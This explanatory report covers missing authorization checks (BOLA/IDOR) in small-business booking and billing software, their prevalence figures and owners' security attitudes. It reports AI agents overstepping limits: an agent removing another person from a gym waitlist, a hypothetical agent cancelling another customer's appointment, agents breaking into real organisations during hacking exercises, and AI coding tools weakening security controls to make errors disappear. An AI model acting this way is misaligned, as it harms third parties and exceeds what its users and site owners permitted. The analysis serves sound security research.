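# AI agents and authorization flaws in small-business software

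## The flaw, the firms and the agents

A small business here means a firm with fewer than 50 staff, and a micro business one with fewer than 10. Small businesses run much of their trade through online software that takes bookings, sends bills and keeps customer records. Some of this software has an authorization flaw: it acts on a record without checking whether the person making the request is allowed to do so. A person usually has to look for such a flaw, but an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a browser or code, can come across one while doing an ordinary task. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian case in which a user asked an agent whether it could move them up a gym-class waitlist, and the agent removed the person at the front.

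### A missing check

Priya, a customer of an invented salon, logs in to its booking page and presses the button to cancel her Thursday haircut. The page sends a request to a server, the computer that holds the salon's diary, and the server removes the appointment. The interface through which an app, website or agent sends such requests is an API (application programming interface). *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an API as a collection of commands that operate on data through some protocol and specify how two pieces of software communicate. The salon's phone app uses the same API as the page, and so can any other program that sends a request in the right form.

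The server should make two checks before it acts on a request. Authentication establishes who is making the request, which Priya's login does. Authorization establishes whether she may take that action on that record. The salon's system checks that a customer is logged in but not whether the appointment she is cancelling is hers, so a request from Priya's account can cancel Tom's appointment.

Nobody at the salon would notice this in daily use, because the page shows Priya only her own bookings. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates the same mistake with invoices. The page lists only the logged-in customer's invoices, and the developer has assumed that she will pick from the list, but the server will fetch any invoice by its number. Security products tend to miss the flaw too. As Barach (2026) explains in *AuthProbe*, which presents a tool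 for detecting it, the improper request comes from a valid login and has a normal form, so a firewall that screens traffic for suspicious content lets it through. Recognizing the request as improper requires knowing who owns which record.

Security specialists call this broken object-level authorization, or BOLA, meaning that a server acts on a record (the "object") without checking that the requester is entitled to it. Many instead call it insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) uses IDOR for the technique of requesting a record directly through an exposed or predictable identifier, and BOLA for the underlying cause, the missing check. By that distinction BOLA is the broader term, since the identifier might also have leaked from elsewhere in the system. MITRE leans toward the same view but says the relationship needs more research,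 and in practice people use the names interchangeably.

If the salon's software replaced its sequential appointment numbers with long random ones, Tom's appointment would be harder to guess but no safer once somebody had the number. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and the US agencies CISA and NSA, recommends random identifiers but warns developers against treating them as a security feature.

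BOLA belongs to a wider class called broken access control, which covers failures to enforce permissions. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a software-security foundation's periodic ranking, puts that class first and groups 40 catalogued weaknesses under it. A related flaw is the function-level failure, where a customer can use a command that only staff should have, such as one that closes the diary for a day. Priya's case is different because she is entitled to use the cancel command, but BOLA lets her use it on someone else's appointment.

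The check can also be present but wrong. Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish missing authorization from incorrect authorization, where the server checks the wrong person, permission or record. They also describe insufficient authorization, where the requester is allowed to access the record but should not see everything in it. For example, Priya may view her own appointment, but perhaps not the stylist's private remarks about her in the same entry.

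What the flaw lets someone do matters as much as its type. If the server shows Priya Tom's appointment, it exposes his name, phone number and habits, and he may never find out. If it lets her cancel the appointment, Tom turns up to find that he has no booking, and the salon has to placate him and may be left with an empty chair. Kaur therefore puts unauthorised changes (deleting, modifying, approving, transferring) in a separate category from unauthorised reading. The difference also matters to someone who only wants to check whether the server would refuse, because trying to read a record leaves it unchanged, while trying to cancel a stranger's appointment on a server with this flaw cancels it.

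### Where small firms get their software

BOLA has to be fixed in the server's code. ACSC, CISA and NSA say such flaws are hard to prevent outside the development process, because each use is different and no standard library or security function deals with them all. At the salon, for example, a customer can cancel her own appointment, a receptionist can cancel anybody's, and a stylist can perhaps cancel only those in her own column. Somebody has to know these rules and write them into every command that touches a booking, and who does this depends on how the salon got its software.

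The salon may rent its software from a specialist vendor that serves thousands of similar firms. The vendor makes the software and usually hosts it, an arrangement called software as a service. The salon cannot see or change the code. Every customer has the flaw until the vendor fixes it, which the vendor can do for all of them at once. Because one system holds many firms' data, the server must also keep each salon's records from other salons' users. Kaur treats a failure to do so as its own type of BOLA. The salon can do little for itself. ACSC, CISA and NSA advise firms in this position to choose reputable vendors. They say firms with the resources may consider testing the service, but caution that tests can interfere with the provider's operations and that firms should take legal advice on what they may test.

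A freelancer may instead have built a system just for the salon. The owner might well have the code but be unable to do anything with it. If the freelancer has moved on, the salon has to find another developer, who must work out how the system was built before repairing it, and the repair helps only that salon.

The salon's website may instead run on an open-source package, code that anyone may read, use and alter. Booking plugins for WordPress, a popular system for building websites, are typical examples, and the public vulnerability database GCVE has an October 2026 record of an IDOR flaw in one of them. Any competent programmer could in principle write the repair, but the package's maintainers usually do it. Each site then has to install the repair, so a flaw can survive for a long time on sites whose owners do not update. For firms that host their own software, ACSC, CISA and NSA recommend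 reviewing the permission checks, scanning regularly and hiring testers, though they concede that some firms may lack the skills or money for testing. They also suggest that such firms consider moving their public websites to software as a service. That is probably sensible for a salon, although it would lose whatever ability it had to fix the code itself.

The newest route is an AI builder. The owner describes the booking system she wants in plain language, and an AI tool writes most of it. The result is called an AI-built or "vibe-coded" application. She can ask the tool to change the code at any time, but she may not know that the ownership check is missing, because the application works normally without it for customers who use the page as intended. The company behind the builder could make its tool add such checks by default, which would help with new applications but would not change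 those already running.

These routes overlap. A freelancer may install an open-source plugin or do the whole job with an AI builder, and the salon may not know which.

### What an agent does when a task is blocked

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals, often ones that users specify in ordinary language, with access to tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. The report uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and the code that connects them to the model. An agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and what has happened so far and proposes a step, a tool carries out the step, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. The company that trains the model, called the model developer, may not be the company that builds the agent.

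Agents differ in how often they stop for human approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which requires approval for sensitive operations, with Perplexity's Comet browser, which proceeds on its own once a user starts it. It also notes that browser agents act on sites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate or verify terms. The owner of our salon, for example, has never dealt with the maker of Priya's agent and may not know that an agent is using the site.

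Suppose Priya asks her agent to book a haircut for Saturday at ten, and the page shows that hour as full. A person would take another time or ring the salon. The agent's model uses the result to decide what to do next, which might be to look for a cancellation list, try a different stylist, report back, or look for another way to get ten o'clock. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after ordinary errors, such as a missing file, an unreachable page or a refused permission, with no malicious user and no planted instructions. It calls unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows such an error an "accidental meltdown", and suggests that developers have optimised agents for helpfulness and task completion without constraining enough how they recover from obstacles. A full hour is not strictly an error, but it gives the agent the same choice between stopping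 and trying something else.

Agents may well use a site's API instead of its visible pages. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) observes that pages are designed for human users and APIs for developers. An agent that can run code, or inspect the traffic between a page and its server, can use either. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) points out that modern websites already run on internal APIs behind the visible page. In its test on 94 sites, direct calls over routes that the system had already learned took 950 milliseconds on average, against 3,404 for an automated browser. Tham's company sells a tool for making such calls, and the tasks only retrieved information, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but it is plausible that direct calls are faster. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also found that agents working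 mainly through APIs offered the best balance of cost and performance. There were exceptions, including an administrative job that a browser agent did in two clicks and that none of the API-based agents found a way to do.

So an agent may bypass the page simply because sending commands directly to the server is faster, even when nothing on the page blocks it. This doesn't matter if the server refuses any action the user isn't allowed to take. But the salon's server doesn't check, and Priya was limited to her own bookings only because the page showed her no others. The agent can now send the server a command to cancel any appointment, and the server will carry it out.

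Giving agents a separate interface does not by itself solve this. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of web services that agents use, notes that tying each call to a user's identity establishes who is acting but not which records that user may access. It adds that a series of calls can break a rule, such as one about eligibility or repeated actions, even when each call is an ordinary business operation. A per-record check would not catch this. For example, a salon might offer each customer only one half-price first visit.

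### Incidental exploitation

Incidental exploitation occurs when an agent pursuing an ordinary task uses a security flaw, though nobody asked it to attack anything. This happens if Priya's agent cancels Tom's appointment to free ten o'clock for her. The definition does not require the agent to have "known" that the missing check was a flaw, which would be hard to establish.

In a criminal attack, someone deliberately tries to access data or systems without permission, often at scale. ACSC, CISA and NSA stress that automated tools let malicious actors find and exploit IDOR flaws in bulk. The attacker may well use an AI agent as the tool, in which case exploiting the flaw is the purpose of the agent's task.

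Authorised security testing uses the same flaws with the owner's consent. Kaur describes how organisations on the platform HackerOne invite researchers to look for vulnerabilities, confirm and repair what the researchers report, and may then publish the report. Barach restricts the AuthProbe tool to systems that its operator owns or has permission to test. The tool works with two or more accounts that the operator controls, so the tester need not experiment on a stranger's booking. However, Lu and Bengio recount several incidents from 2026 in which agents on assigned hacking exercises broke into real organisations outside the exercise. Those break-ins were unauthorised, but they were not incidental in the sense used here, because evaluators had given the agents an attack to carry out.

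It is harder to decide when a user has asked an agent to cheat. "Get me Saturday at ten, and bump someone if you have to" is a request to harm another customer, and an agent that complies is following instructions. "Do whatever you can to get me in on Saturday" is less clear. People say such things to human assistants without meaning that another customer should lose an appointment, and a reasonable reading would keep the agent within the salon's rules. A user who later learns how the agent got the slot, and keeps it, is somewhat closer to the first case.

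These cases can look identical to the salon. Its server logs a well-formed cancellation from a logged-in customer whether Priya told her agent to send it, the agent did so on its own, or a criminal opened an account to send it. To tell the cases apart, the salon would need the user's instruction and a record of the agent's steps, and it normally has neither.

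## How often authorization flaws are found

Published figures for the share of applications with broken access control range from under 4% to 100%, and both extremes come from the same edition of OWASP's ranking. The figures differ mainly because researchers measure different things. OWASP averages test results over many types of weakness, while other researchers classify published bug reports or examine each application in a set. Hardly any of them separately measure BOLA, the missing ownership check that would let Priya cancel Tom's appointment, so each figure needs some interpretation before it can be applied to the salon.

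### An average over 40 weaknesses

For the 2025 edition of its Top 10, OWASP pooled test results on more than 2.8 million applications. Most of the named contributors are companies that test software or sell tools for doing so, such as Veracode, Semgrep and Bugcrowd. OWASP asked them how many applications they had tested in each year from 2021 and in how many they had found each catalogued weakness, counting an application once per weakness however many instances it had. It reports that, on average, 3.73% of the applications had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in the broken access control category.

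OWASP's page on that category opens by stating that 100% of applications tested had some form of broken access control, as quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized*. Tanner (2026), in *Broken Access Control*, an article for the testing company StackHawk, traces the figure to a mix-up between two measures in OWASP's table. Coverage is the percentage of applications that testers checked for a weakness, and incidence is the percentage of those checked in which they found it. The 100% is the maximum coverage, which means that at least one contributor tested all its applications for the category. Average coverage was 42.93%, and average incidence was 3.74%, close to the 3.73% in OWASP's introduction.

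Tanner found the same confusion behind a widely quoted 94% from the 2021 edition, where maximum coverage was 94.55%. The correction is convincing because the figures match to the decimal and because StackHawk, which sells a tool for finding these flaws, would gain more from the alarming number than from correcting it. The 100% can therefore be disregarded.

The 3.73% is the average of the incidence rates for the 40 individual weaknesses, not the share of applications with at least one of them. For example, if four weaknesses are each present in four of 100 applications, the average incidence is 4%. If the same four applications have all four weaknesses, 4% of applications have at least one. If each weakness is in different applications, 16% do.

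With 40 weaknesses, the gap between the rate for a single weakness and the share of applications with at least one can be much wider. Suppose each weakness is present in 3.73% of applications, independently of the others. Each is then absent from 96.27% of applications, so the share with none of the 40 is 0.9627 to the power of 40, or about 22%. The other 78% or so would have at least one.

Independence here means that finding one weakness in an application makes a second no more likely, which is unlikely to hold for real software. A developer who forgot the ownership check on the salon's cancel command has probably forgotten it on the reschedule command too, and a programming framework that enforces ownership by default would prevent several weaknesses at once. Such clustering concentrates the weaknesses in fewer applications, so the share with at least one falls below 78%. The calculation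 also gives all 40 weaknesses the same rate, whereas the table that Tanner reproduces has a maximum incidence of 20.15%. Unequal rates with the same average would raise the result somewhat, because the chance that an application has none of the weaknesses is highest when the rates are equal.

Without assuming that the weaknesses occur independently, OWASP's averages fit any share of applications with at least one weakness from about 20% to 100%. The share would be about 20% if the most common weakness had a rate of 20.15% and every application with any of the others also had that one. It could reach 100% because 40 weaknesses at 3.73% each come to about one and a half per application, enough for every application to have one if they were spread evenly. Even this range treats the 40 rates as describing a single set of applications, but contributors tested different applications for different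 weaknesses.

None of these shares measures how common BOLA is, because the category also covers other flaws, such as those that let someone reach files outside the intended folder or make a server send requests on an attacker's behalf. An application can have one of these flaws even if all its ownership checks are correct.

Automated testing tends to miss absent ownership checks. OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, and that it may take years before testers can reliably check for a weakness at scale. Tanner explains that a scanner that logs in with only one account cannot test whether one customer can reach another's record. The pooled data therefore probably understate how common BOLA is, by an unknown amount.

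The OWASP figures also don't show that the problem is growing. Contributors recorded 318,487 occurrences of broken access control for the 2021 edition and 1,839,701 for the 2025 edition, nearly six times as many. But the number of applications rose more than fivefold, from over 500,000 to over 2.8 million, and OWASP widened the category from 34 weaknesses to 40. Tanner attributes most of the increase to the larger dataset. Average incidence fell from 3.81% to 3.74%, but that small change means little because the two editions had largely different contributors.

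### What bug reports can show

Bug reports often contain enough detail to distinguish BOLA from related flaws. Kaur started with the 200 most upvoted public HackerOne reports from January 2021 to January 2026 that were tagged as IDOR or improper access control. Kaur kept the 122 that identified a specific record, showed that someone had gained access to another person's or organisation's data, and gave at least one technical detail. Kaur fully classified 107 of these and confirmed 84 as BOLA.

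A language model did much of the sorting under fixed definitions, and human reviewers settled the doubtful cases. As a check, Kaur coded 20 reports without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it on the type of flaw in 17. The three disagreements were mostly about whether a flaw involved reading a record directly or acting on it.

In 35 of the 84 confirmed cases (41.7%), the flaw let a user act on someone else's record, for example by deleting it, changing it or approving something. In another 31, a user could read a record by supplying its identifier. The rest fell into smaller groups, including seven cases in which one organisation could reach another's data. Across all groups, Kaur counted 39 cases (46.4%) in which the user could make some kind of change, including 13 deletions.

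A few organisations supplied many of the reports, including 13 from HackerOne's own bug bounty programme and nine from the US Department of Defense. When Kaur gave each of the 29 programmes equal weight, the share of flaws that let a user act on a record fell from 41.7% to 32.4%, slightly below the 37.5% that let a user read one directly. Sampling error is also large, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.7% to 52.4% for the unweighted figure. It seems safe to conclude that flaws permitting changes are common among reported cases, but it is unclear whether they outnumber read-only ones.

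None of this shows what share of applications have BOLA, because nobody knows how many applications HackerOne's researchers examined without finding the flaw, or how long they spent on each. Researchers also choose their targets, and presumably prefer those that pay. Their reports become public only if the organisation runs a public programme and agrees to disclosure, and Kaur selected from those by upvotes, which probably favours the more striking ones. Only one of Kaur's 84 cases came from financial technology. Kaur attributes this to conservative disclosure and regulation, and doubts that financial software has fewer flaws. A salon-software vendor with no bug bounty programme would contribute no reports, however many authorization checks its product lacked.

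Counting tagged reports would overstate the number of broken object-level authorization (BOLA) flaws by more than a factor of two. Only 84 of the 200 tagged reports (42%) were confirmed as BOLA. Many of the others described a different kind of flaw, and some were too vague to classify.

The reports do show that organizations with money and expertise still have authorization flaws. Kaur's cases include GitHub, Mozilla, Shopify and HackerOne itself, all of which have security staff and pay or invite outsiders to look for flaws. The reports also support the advice against relying on obscure identifiers. Among the 51 cases where the report gave the identifier's format, 31 involved sequential numbers and 20 involved something else, such as a username, an email address or an encoded value.

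### An audit of AI-built applications

An audit can show what share of applications have flaws, which bug reports cannot, because the auditor chooses the applications before looking for flaws. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited software written almost entirely by AI tools. They searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for projects with traces of the AI coding tools Claude Code or Lovable. They kept projects whose first version came from the AI and in which AI accounted for at least 90% of both the recorded changes and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. The researchers drew 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were live on the internet.

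The researchers audited each application four times, using two AI agents with two sets of security instructions. These audits produced 11,150 raw reports, and merging duplicates left 2,125 candidate flaws. Another agent then traced whether someone could exploit each candidate and tried to construct a harmless test against the live site. Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,287 that remained and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

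Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and 128 (64%) had at least one broken access control flaw. Allowing for sampling error, the share of all 984 live applications with an access control flaw is probably about 57% to 70%. The authors rated about four-fifths of the access control flaws as high or critical.

The same data provide a rough test of the independence assumption behind the 78%. Deng and colleagues counted 339 access control flaws in the 200 applications. If the flaws had been spread at random, about 82% of the applications would have had at least one. In fact 64% did, so the flaws were clustered, as one would expect if some projects handle permissions badly throughout.

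Deng and colleagues also examined how the flaws got into the code. They trace 110 of the 1,186 flaws to checks that the AI tool applied in one place but not elsewhere. In one project, for example, it added a permission check to a new group of commands but left 11 older ones unguarded. They trace 100 flaws to repairs in which the tool removed a visible error by weakening the security control that had caused it. These repairs made the application work, as the user had asked.

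The audit seems to have missed little. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found no flaws that the method had missed. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application.

It is harder to say what the sample represents. The projects' creators made their code public, and in the full collection of 9,041 projects, the median time between the first and last recorded changes was a little over eight days. Some projects may be running real businesses, but many could be experiments with hardly any users. A vendor that has sold booking software for ten years has had more time to find its mistakes and more customers to complain about them. The auditors could also read the source code, which ordinary customers and their agents usually cannot read in full, so 64% is not the chance that someone using an application would come across a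 flaw.

The researchers also did not audit a matching set of applications written by people. They print OWASP's 3.74% next to their own 64% but warn against a direct comparison because the two datasets differ in scope and method. Comparing them would also be misleading because 3.74% is an average rate per weakness, while 64% is the share of applications with at least one. The hypothetical 78% is the closer OWASP counterpart, and the AI-built applications do not look unusually bad next to it. It is therefore unclear whether they are worse than other small firms' software.

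The 64% figure may also soon be out of date, since newer building tools may well produce fewer flaws by default. In the researchers' experiments, better security instructions and a hardened version of the building tool reduced the number of flaws but did not remove them all.

### Scans from outside

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports a much lower figure for Lovable alone. Applications built with Lovable commonly keep their data in an outside database service that relies on row-level security, which is rules about which rows of a table each user may read or change. If nobody sets these rules properly, anyone may be able to retrieve the rows. In March 2025, Palmer and a colleague ran a script over 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed tables included users, transactions and subscriptions.

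The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it would have missed a flaw like the salon's, which appears once a customer has an account. The 10.3% figure is therefore probably an undercount of access control flaws in these projects. Other factors may have inflated it. Palmer doesn't say how many of the exposed tables held data that was meant to be public, and both researchers worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of vulnerabilities, records Lovable's objection that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own application. That objection concerns who was at fault and does not affect the count.

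The same set of applications could easily produce both Palmer's 10.3% and the later audit's 64%, because Palmer's script tested for one kind of database mistake from outside, while the auditors read all the code and looked for every kind of access control flaw. The projects also differ, since a public showcase probably favours more finished ones. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026) says that roughly 70% of Lovable applications had row-level security switched off entirely, but it names no study behind the claim, so the figure deserves little weight.

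The security company RedAccess ran a far larger search in 2026, but news outlets report its results differently. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the company found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site summarising a WIRED report, more than 5,000 applications had practically no login or other security, and close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. About 1.3% of the 380,000 assets exposed sensitive data by Axios' account, and about 0.5% did by PPC Land's.

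Neither percentage is a flaw rate. The 380,000 "assets" are not necessarily separate applications, and many are presumably public on purpose, as a restaurant's menu would be. RedAccess used ordinary search engines to find applications on the platforms' own domains, so it would have missed any at a firm's own web address and any that the search engines had not indexed.

The platforms raised a similar objection. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that public applications are expected to be reachable on the internet. Base44 said that owners had deliberately made two of the applications public, and its parent company, Wix, pointed out that anyone can fabricate an application that seems to hold real data. WIRED could not confirm that everything it saw was genuine, and the total number of real leaks is uncertain. But Axios verified several exposed applications, including one with a British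 cabinet supplier's full customer-service conversations, and RedAccess says that the apparent owners of a few dozen applications confirmed the exposure when it contacted them.

The larger problem for the salon's case is that RedAccess looked for missing logins. The salon's system has a login, so RedAccess would have counted it as protected, along with every other application whose only flaw was BOLA. The scan is good evidence that people publish AI-built applications without thinking about who can open them, but it does not provide even a minimum estimate of how common BOLA is.

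### One flaw or thousands

The number of flaws found can depend as much on how the researcher counts them as on where she looks. In 2023, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested only Easy!Appointments, an open-source scheduler. It resembles the software in the salon example, with separate roles for customers, service staff, secretaries and administrators. Using its own AI-based detection tool, the team found 15 BOLA flaws, each in a different part of the API, and rated nine of them critical.

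One of these flaws let a secretary change the appointments of staff she did not work for. The scheduler's pages offered her no way to do this, but the API accepted the command. Other flaws let users with limited rights alter customer records or the system's settings. The team reported the flaws to the maintainers in August 2023. The maintainers confirmed them that October and released a version for general use that fixed them in July 2024.

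The number of flaws is weak evidence of how common BOLA is, although Unit 42 treats it as a sign of prevalence. The team chose one product and had a detection tool to demonstrate. The flaws it found were probably one omission repeated across the API, since the server did too little to check who was calling. OWASP's method would count Easy!Appointments as one affected application, the same as a product with a single flaw. The case does show that a working scheduler with a permission system and an active community of developers could lack ownership checks on most of what mattered and remain in use.

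The opposite problem arises when many customers depend on one server, because a flaw there is counted once however many customers it affects. The Next Web describes a BOLA flaw in the API that Lovable's customers use to manage their projects. Anyone with a free account could reach other users' source code and, in some cases, the database passwords inside it. A researcher reported the flaw on 3 March 2026. Lovable corrected it for new projects but not for existing ones, which were still exposed 48 days after the report. The flaw affected thousands of projects, including some whose own code may have had all the right checks.

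The same article reports that Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 flaws in an education application that Lovable had featured on its site. The worst was a reversed access check, which blocked logged-in users and gave full access to visitors who had not logged in. The application exposed 18,697 user records. This single case came to light because it was so severe, so it can't show how common such flaws are. It does show that being featured doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested an application's permissions.

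### A range for small-business software

None of these studies used a representative sample of small-business software. Building such a sample would start with a list of the booking, billing and customer-record systems that small firms use, including custom-built systems that no vendor lists. Testers would need the owners' permission and at least two accounts on each system. They would also have to test whether one account could change the other's records as well as read them, since Kaur's cases suggest that testing only read access would miss a large part of the problem.

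Without that, a defensible estimate is that between 10% and 65% of the applications small firms use have at least one broken access control flaw. The lower figure is based on Palmer's scan, which covered only homepages and so probably missed many flaws in the projects it scanned. The upper figure is based on the audit by Deng and colleagues, which was thorough but examined young, hastily built applications. OWASP's data do not narrow the range, because they are compatible with most of it and with higher figures too.

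Both ends of the range come from AI-built software, so applying it to established vendors' products is an extrapolation, and a careful vendor's product could well be safer than the lower figure suggests. The share of applications with BOLA can't be larger than the share with any access control flaw, but no study here measures it across a defined set of applications. Multiplying the range by Kaur's 42% would be a mistake, because that figure is the share of a set of tagged reports that turned out to be BOLA, and nothing suggests that applications divide in the same proportion.

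The share of applications with a flaw can also differ greatly from the share of firms exposed to it. Suppose there are ten booking products, nine with 100 customer firms each and one with 9,100. If only one product has the flaw, 10% of the products are affected, but the share of firms exposed is 91% if it is the largest product and 1% if it is one of the others. An estimate for firms would need each vendor's customer numbers as well as its test results.

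## What small firms report about their security

A salon owner could ask her software vendor whether its server stops customers from cancelling other people's appointments. Surveys suggest that few owners ask such questions. The cyber attacks they report are usually fraudulent emails, and their worst incident of the year typically costs them nothing. These surveys are better evidence of what owners worry about than of how secure their software is, because owners can report only what they have noticed.

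### The UK's annual survey

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is the latest in an annual series from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The research company Ipsos picked firms at random from a commercial database and questioned 2,112 of them for DSIT between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It weighted the answers to match the country's businesses by size, sector and region. The sample included 1,154 micro businesses and 507 firms with 10 to 49 staff. DSIT uses "small" only for the second group, so its figures for small firms leave out micro businesses.

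The survey also leaves out sole traders and firms with no online presence. A hairdresser who works alone and takes bookings through an app is therefore missing from the results, although she may use the same software as the salon.

DSIT puts the margin of error for the whole business sample at up to 2.6 percentage points either way. The sample includes only 507 small firms, so the margin for that group is at least four points, and modest gaps between micro and small firms may reflect sampling error. The UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, found the survey clear and insightful in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), but criticised DSIT for not communicating this kind of uncertainty clearly enough.

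### Many attacks, little cost

In the survey, 42% of micro businesses and 46% of small ones reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 65% of medium and 69% of large businesses. These figures include attempts that a firm's defences stopped. Phishing, in which staff receive fraudulent emails or land on fraudulent websites, affected 38% of all businesses. Of the businesses that reported a breach or attack, 88% had experienced phishing and 51% had experienced only phishing. Only 1% of all businesses said outsiders had gained unauthorised access to their files or networks, which is the category closest to misuse of an authorization flaw.

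DSIT also asked what the most disruptive incident had cost, including staff time and longer-term costs. Micro and small businesses answered as follows.

| Perceived cost of the worst incident | All that reported a breach or attack | Those that suffered an outcome, such as lost money or data |
|---|---|---|
| Median | £0 | £560 |
| 75th percentile | £190 | £3,000 |
| 90th percentile | £1,140 | £10,000 |
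| 95th percentile | £4,000 | £14,440 |
| Number of firms | 680 | 122 |

At least half of the affected firms said their worst incident cost them nothing. DSIT warns that this means they had no direct financial loss, not that the harm was negligible. But an owner who judges the risk by her own experience would have little reason to spend more on security. Fewer than half of micro and small firms reported any incident, and only about one in 50 had one that it thought cost £4,000 or more.

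The figures also cover only the firm's own costs. If somebody cancels Tom's appointment, the salon might count the empty chair and the receptionist's time, but not Tom's wasted afternoon unless he demanded something for it. Among businesses that reported a breach or attack, 4% received customer complaints and 1% gave compensation or discounts.

### Trusting the supplier

Only 12% of micro businesses and 22% of small ones had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses.

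Firms pay little more attention to security when they buy software. Across businesses of all sizes, 22% told DSIT that security mattered to a large extent. Another 38% said it was not a major concern because they bought from established companies, and 12% did not consider it at all.

Buying from an established company is a reasonable shortcut for someone who can't inspect the code, but it offers limited protection against a missing ownership check, since Kaur's cases included GitHub and Shopify. Asking about security may not help much either. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT that the firm's new customer-management software did not support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The interviewee had pointed this out while the firm was introducing the software, but the firm adopted it anyway.

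Buyers could ask vendors about the UK government's Software Security Code of Practice, a voluntary set of principles for organisations that develop or sell software, launched in May 2025. When interviewers named the code, 21% of micro businesses and 23% of small ones said they had heard of it. Those figures may be too high, because only 14% of micro businesses recognised Cyber Essentials, a much older government certification scheme. Some people probably say yes to any plausible title. Only 11% of businesses require their suppliers to hold a security standard or accreditation.

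An Israeli study, *Mind the Gap* (2025), helps explain why owners leave so much to others. Chang, Heller and colleagues interviewed 21 people who made security decisions at firms with 6 to 100 staff, then surveyed 322 more through an online panel. About 18% of the surveyed firms had more than 50 staff, so the study is not purely about small businesses. Fewer than 8% of the survey's respondents were owners, while 72% were managers who reported to the owner or chief executive.

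Almost all the interviewees kept backups or ran their services in the cloud. Most had no interest in how this worked and tended to assume that anything in the cloud was backed up and secure. One moved her firm to the cloud on the day some of her lawyer clients paid a ransom to recover their computers.

This trust is partly justified. A hosting company probably protects data against a failed disk or a stolen laptop better than a small office can. But the booking program running on the hosting company's computers may still fail to check who owns an appointment.

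The interviewees trusted their consultants in much the same way. Many had hired an individual technician on somebody's recommendation and accepted whatever the technician advised. One interviewee, who had access to clients' bank accounts for tax work, described approving charges of 30 or 50 shekels a month by email without understanding them. A restaurant owner did not think about cyber risk because the credit card company insured the payments.

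UK firms rely on outsiders too, with 44% of micro businesses and 64% of small ones using an external cyber security provider, according to DSIT. Such a provider can set up the salon's computers, passwords and backups properly, but normally neither the provider nor the salon can fix the booking vendor's code.

### What owners think they must protect

Chang and colleagues' interviewees named four kinds of digital asset: customer data, employee data, the information and systems that keep the business running, and intellectual property such as engineering plans. They mostly valued these assets by how a loss would affect the firm. The head of a survey company feared a server crash because its surveys usually have to close within 24 hours. A jam manufacturer saw no harm in a leak, since the information was not secret and production would continue. One software business worried about its code but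 not its customer information, which it did not expect to lead to lawsuits.

Hardly anyone mentioned unauthorised changes to individual records. One interviewee who handled health data did, and could imagine an intruder altering a patient's instructions and causing the wrong treatment. A booking system has a milder version of this problem, but a salon owner who thinks of security as keeping data secret and backed up could easily overlook it.

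Chang and colleagues asked survey respondents what would happen if all their firm's digital assets were lost or stolen. Of the respondents, 42% expected bankruptcy or a significant fall in income, 53% expected medium or minor damage, and 5% expected none. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the likelihood of an attack in the coming year at 3.4 on average. Many therefore seem to regard a cyber attack as potentially disastrous but fairly unlikely, whereas a flaw that occasionally makes one customer lose an appointment is neither disastrous nor unlikely.

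Chang and colleagues then built a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates relationships among several measures at once. The model has five measures of awareness:

- whether respondents recognise that security matters to the business;
- whether they think an attack is likely;
- whether they feel they know enough about precautions;
- whether they see a need to act;
- whether they have the resources to do so.

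It also includes "relative cautiousness", the number of protective measures a firm has compared with the number expected for a firm with similar data and online services.

In the model, people who have experienced an attack tend to perceive a higher risk, and those who perceive a higher risk tend to be more confident in their knowledge. But more confident people tend to be less aware of the need to act. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that people who think they understand the precautions can wrongly conclude they have done enough.

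The model is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. To score awareness of the need to act, the researchers compared a firm's relative cautiousness with the respondent's own rating of its protection. A high rating without matching precautions produced a low score. Respondents who are confident in their knowledge will probably also rate their firm's protection highly, which lowers the score. The scoring method could therefore have produced at least part of the negative relationship. The positive relationship between cautiousness and the score is also partly built in, because cautiousness is used to calculate the score.

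The result on past attacks does not have this problem. In a separate regression that controlled for size, sector, revenue and use of technology, respondents whose firms had experienced an attack had about 70% lower odds of rating the risk at 1 or 2 out of 10 (coefficient −1.19). Experiencing an attack probably makes people rate the risk higher, though people who already expect attacks may also notice more of them.

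### Low spending and underinvestment

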